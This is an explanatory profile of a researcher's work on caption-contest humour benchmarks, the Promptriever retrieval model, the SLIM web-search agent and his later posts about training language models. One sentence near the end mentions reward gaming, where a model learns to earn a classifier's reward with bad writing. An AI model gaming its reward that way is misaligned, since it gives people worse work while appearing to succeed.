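Choosing between two captions had also become a fairly easy test. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 Turbo scored about 70% on such pairs, and instead asks models to find one top-ten caption among several ranked 1,000th to 1,009th.

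The newest scores on the 2023 tasks come from *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), by Vural, Kukul and colleagues, including Mankoff. They trained an openly available multimodal model in three stages. It first read material about caption writing. It then practised on worked examples that identify what is odd in the picture and explain how a caption makes sense of it. These examples were based on the cartoon descriptions that Hessel's team had released. Finally, the model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for choosing the right caption. When it chose correctly, it was also rewarded for reasoning that fitted the picture and followed good caption style.

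The table shows accuracy in per cent for the largest version, IRS-72B, and for o3, both given the images. The last two columns use pairs of captions from the ranks shown.

| | Matching | Ranking | Top 10 or 1,000–1,009 | 30–39 or 300–309 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.3 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| IRS-72B | 69.3 | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |
| Non-experts | 53.0 | 65.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| One expert | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |

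Matching from the image improved most clearly, with the best score rising from 62.3% in 2023 to 83.3%. Vural and colleagues suggest that o3 may have benefited from having more New Yorker material in its training data. Progress on ranking looks smaller because GPT-4 had already scored 73.3% on the crowd's favourites in 2023, though it worked from written descriptions. When both captions were reasonably popular, as in the last column, no score was much better than guessing.

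The human scores vary even more than the models'. Three people close to the project got 94% on matching in 2023, while the 21 participants recruited for the later study got 53%. Whether o3 has reached "human level" therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

The expert's results also count against part of Hessel's claim that doing well on these tasks is "necessary, but not sufficient" for understanding humor. The expert, a professional, got every matching item right but agreed with the crowd on only 60% of the wider-spaced pairs and 40% of the closer ones. Someone can evidently understand these jokes and still rank them differently from the voters, so doing well at ranking is not really necessary for understanding. Matching and explanation are better candidates for necessary skills.

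On 4 December 2026, The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* reported that the new model had beaten non-experts at ranking, by 76.1% to 65.6%. The strongest commercial model in the study was o3, from 2025, so current models may well do better.

The article also raised the question of whether AI that understands humour could write it. In *On the Wings of Imagination*, Shang and colleagues (2026) worked on this by developing a method for prompting models to write captions. They tested it on two caption-contest datasets, one of them from Hessel's 2023 paper. GPT-5, acting as judge, scored the method's captions significantly higher than those from the other methods tested.

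## What did he do at Samaya AI, and where did he go next?

Samaya AI sells AI agents to financial firms. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine. In a press release about its $43.5 million funding round in May 2025, the company says its agents' work includes investment research, client advice and due diligence on deals. The investors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

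Researchers from several large labs, including AI2, founded Samaya AI in 2022, according to Fortune (2025). They believed that a product built for one field would do better there than a general-purpose language model. Maithra Raghu, the chief executive, argues that standard models tend to give generic answers, make things up and rely on out-of-date knowledge.

Hessel was on what he calls the founding team from October 2023, the year after the company was founded, until the summer of 2025. He lists the job on his CV as research. The two papers he wrote with Samaya colleagues are about search in general, not finance, and both came out of internships at the company. Hessel names their lead authors, Orion Weller and Howard Yen, among the doctoral students he co-hosted.

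### Promptriever

Hessel was the last of six authors on *Promptriever* (Weller, Van Durme and colleagues, 2024), which describes a retrieval model trained to accept search conditions in plain English. Retrieval models find the documents that best match a query. Someone looking for James Cameron films that were made before 2022 and not co-directed usually has to set filters or try several wordings, but can state those conditions directly in a Promptriever query. Hessel and two others list Samaya AI as their affiliation, and the other three, including Weller, list Johns Hopkins University. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

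Promptriever is a bi-encoder. It turns the query and each passage into separate vectors, much as CLIP does with captions and images, and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Because the passage vectors don't depend on the query, a search engine can compute them in advance. A cross-encoder instead reads the query and a passage together, which tends to be more accurate but takes far more computation.

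The model started out as Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Language models can adapt to instructions, but they lose this ability in ordinary retrieval training, which teaches them only to match queries with passages on the same subject. Some earlier retrieval models did train with "instructions", but these were a fixed sentence placed before every query in a dataset. Weller and colleagues instead gave each query its own:

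1. They took MS MARCO, a dataset with about 491,000 web searches. Each search comes with a relevant passage and 30 "hard negatives", which look relevant but are not.
2. Llama 3 wrote an instruction for each query that narrowed what counts as relevant. For a question about a type of volcanic eruption, for example, the instruction also asked for information about how it forms. Instructions ranged from 16 to 374 words. Some excluded certain content, and others described the person searching.
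3. Another model, FollowIR-7B, checked whether the original passage still fitted. In about 15% of cases it did not, and the researchers substituted a passage written by GPT-4o.
4. GPT-4o also wrote three passages per query that answered the query but broke the instruction. The researchers call these "instruction negatives". Only about two in three came out as intended, so FollowIR-7B filtered them.
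5. The model trained on the new data and the original MS MARCO data together, learning to score relevant passages above the negatives.

FollowIR-7B seems to have been a good enough filter. Four people who did the same task agreed with it on 84% of 64 items and with each other on 75% of 32 items, though these are small samples.

The main comparison is with RepLLaMA, which has the same base model and training settings but was trained only on the original data. Sensitivity measures how well the ranking changes in response to an instruction, from −100 (the model does the opposite) through 0 (no change) to 100 (it follows the instruction perfectly). The other rows in the table run from 0 to 100.

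| | RepLLaMA | Promptriever | FollowIR-7B (cross-encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to instructions | −3.1 | 11.2 | 12.2 |
| Ranking quality with instructions | 23.0 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| Lowest score over ten wordings | 50.2 | 63.1 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary searches, 13 datasets | 54.9 | 55.0 | Not reported |

Promptriever gained its new ability with almost no loss in ordinary search performance. It came within a point of FollowIR-7B on sensitivity, despite being a kind of model that needs much less compute. But 11.2 is a low score on a scale that goes up to 100, and even the best of these models often failed to act on what the user asked for.

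To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers trained versions of the model on different data.

| Training data | Sensitivity to instructions |
|---|---|
| Queries only (RepLLaMA) | −3.1 |
| Queries repeated until as long as an instruction | −3.1 |
| Queries with generic instructions | −3.0 |
| Real instructions attached to the wrong queries | −0.9 |
| Real instructions attached to the right queries | 5.7 |
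| The same, with instruction negatives | 8.8 |
| The same, with all the MS MARCO data (Promptriever) | 11.2 |

Longer queries made no difference, so the model was responding to the content of the instructions. Weller and colleagues had added the instruction negatives because they thought a model could otherwise do just as well in training while ignoring the instructions. That worry was somewhat overdone, since matching instructions to the right queries raised sensitivity by 6.6 points without any instruction negatives. Adding the negatives raised it another 3.1 points. The last step doubled the amount of training data, so some of its 2.4-point gain may come from volume alone.

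The recipe also worked on other base models. Versions built on Mistral and Llama 3.1 scored between 9.8 and 11.8 on sensitivity.

People often try to improve a language model's answers with general encouragement, such as asking it to think carefully or offering it a tip. The researchers tried ten such prompts on the 13 ordinary search datasets. With the best prompt for each dataset, Promptriever's average rose by 1.4 points, while RepLLaMA's fell by 0.1 and that of BM25, a standard keyword method, by 5.0.

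The 1.4-point gain is probably an overestimate, because on six of the datasets the researchers picked the best prompt after seeing the test scores. The average gain on those six was about 2.3 points. The other seven datasets had spare queries, so the researchers chose a prompt using ten of those and tested it on the rest, and the average gain was about 0.6 points. The more modest claim that prompts helped Promptriever but not the other two is well supported.

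### Lost in the Maze

Some questions take dozens of searches to answer. One in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, asks for the birth name of a person who took a coordinator job in 2012 and was later promoted, has a child born in the United States, and released a first single between 2010 and 2015. The person is a Kenyan actor. An agent that settles too early on a Filipina actress can spend most of its searches on the wrong country.

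*Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee et al., 2025) examines why agents fail on such questions and presents a simpler agent called SLIM. The paper came out in October 2025, after Hessel had left, but its affiliations are Princeton University and Samaya AI. Hessel was sixth of eight authors.

Much of the trouble was with the context window, the amount of text a language model can take in at once. In ReAct, a common design, every search returns the full text of ten web pages, which soon fills the window. Search-o1 has a language model summarise the pages first, but it still has to fetch and read all of them, so it tends to run out of its allotted tool calls. A more elaborate system from the company Hugging Face, with one agent managing another, often stopped early, and in 10% of cases it did not search at all.

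SLIM keeps the text short in three ways:

1. Its search tool returns only titles, addresses and short snippets.
2. If a result looks promising, the model can open that page with a separate tool, which returns only the section most relevant to what it is looking for.
3. After a set number of steps, the model summarises everything so far, and the summary replaces the full history.

With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, SLIM correctly answered 56% of a sample of 300 BrowseComp questions, compared with 48% for Search-o1 at a similar cost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, it scored 33%, six points ahead of the next best open-source system. It made a sixth to a quarter as many tool calls as the other systems.

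SLIM also did better with smaller models, though not all the comparisons are equally fair. With GLM-4.7 Flash, it scored 17.3% on BrowseComp for about 5 cents a question, while Search-o1 scored 7.7% for about 16 cents. With GPT-OSS-120B, SLIM's lead was larger (20.0% to 6.0%), but it also cost almost three times as much. With Tongyi-DeepResearch, already trained with RL for this sort of work, SLIM led by about five points on BrowseComp and was level on Humanity's Last Exam.

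Yen and colleagues also sorted the mistakes on BrowseComp by type, using simple rules and a language model as judge. The table shows the percentages for o3. The last column shows how much of what the agent stated had no support in the pages it found, counting only wrong answers where it did not give up.

| | Correct | Gave up | Found the answer but did not use it | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
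| ReAct | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 56.7 |
| Hugging Face | 20.0 | 32.3 | 1.7 | 96.2 |
| Search-o1 | 48.3 | 4.3 | 26.0 | 46.8 |
| SLIM | 56.0 | 27.7 | 30.7 | 19.0 |

SLIM made far fewer unsupported statements than the others. It also gave up much more often than Search-o1, but giving up is usually better than making something up, especially in a field like finance. The fourth column shows SLIM's biggest remaining problem, which was failing to recognise the right answer in the text it had collected. SLIM failed on 44% of the questions, and in roughly seven out of ten of those failures, the answer was somewhere in that text.

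### Work with academic colleagues

Hessel kept publishing with Choi and others from his AI2 years. WildChat, published at ICLR in 2024, is a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. In May 2024, the title on Hessel's homepage gave its size as 570,000 conversations, but the final title gives it as one million. Largely the same group then released WildVis, a tool for exploring chat logs on that scale.

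*The Art of Saying No* (2024), led by Faeze Brahman, is about when a language model should not comply with a request. The Delphi study of machine moral judgement, led by Liwei Jiang, came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Hessel was tenth of fourteen authors on the first and tenth of eighteen on the second, so his part in both was probably small. He was last author, a position that often goes to the senior researcher, on a 2024 paper with his former intern Anthony Sicilia about forecasting uncertainty in conversations.

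### The move to Anthropic

Hessel (2025) announced on Bluesky on 20 August that he had made "the difficult decision to move on from Samaya AI" a few weeks earlier. He thanked his collaborators for two exciting years and said he would join Anthropic the following month. He did not give a reason for the move or say what he would work on in the post.

In March 2026, his homepage listed him as "a researcher at Anthropic", with no team or more specific title. A January 2026 list of his publications has at least 62 papers going back to 2013. The latest is *Lost in the Maze*, so the list includes nothing from his time at Anthropic.

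### Remarks on AI

Hessel's 2023 interviews were mostly about humour, while his Bluesky posts from late 2024 and 2025 are more often about how to build and train language models.

On 20 December 2024, he wrote that he was not an "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) person, meaning someone focused on AI that can match people across most kinds of work. But he found two methods "quite promising for problems with easily verified solutions", such as some mathematics, coding and ARC problems. ARC is a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, and researchers were then discussing o3's high score on it.

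The first method was RL with a process reward model, which scores the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The second was to use more computing power when the model answers, such as by having it try many times. The next day, Hessel summed up the appeal as "Sample and verify go brr", internet slang for brute force that works. He was commenting on an earlier attempt at ARC, in which someone had GPT-4o produce thousands of candidate solutions per puzzle and got 50% on the test set.

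Both methods depend on having a way to check answers. If a program can test an answer, wrong attempts waste only computing time, and the same test can supply the reward for training. In Hessel's earlier RL papers, the reward often came from a classifier that scored the text, and a model can learn to score well with bad writing. It is harder to earn the reward with bad work when the model must match a known answer or write a working program.

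His expectation has held up well. Mathematics and coding have been among the areas where AI has improved fastest since 2024, and RL on answers that can be checked is now a standard part of training. This kind of RL has also spread to web search. Yen and colleagues describe a popular approach in which researchers generate questions whose known answers take many searches to find, then train agents on them. His post only made a prediction about problems with easily verified solutions, though, and only about "some" of those in mathematics and coding.

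Other posts were practical. In November 2024, he warned about search systems that pick out likely documents with a fast method and then have a language model re-rank them. He pointed to research showing that the re-ranking generalises poorly as the list gets longer. A week later, he wrote that making models answer in a structured format such as JSON was useful, but that a custom format with fewer words is often better when speed matters, because models take much longer to write text than to read it.

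In June 2025, he said he was bothered by how loosely people used the terms "tool", "agent" and especially "multi-agent system", and planned to adopt the definitions in another researcher's blog post. The same month, he called for a return to eight-page papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and for length limits on authors' replies to reviewers. He also joked that Americans would sooner invest billions in self-driving cars than build public transport.
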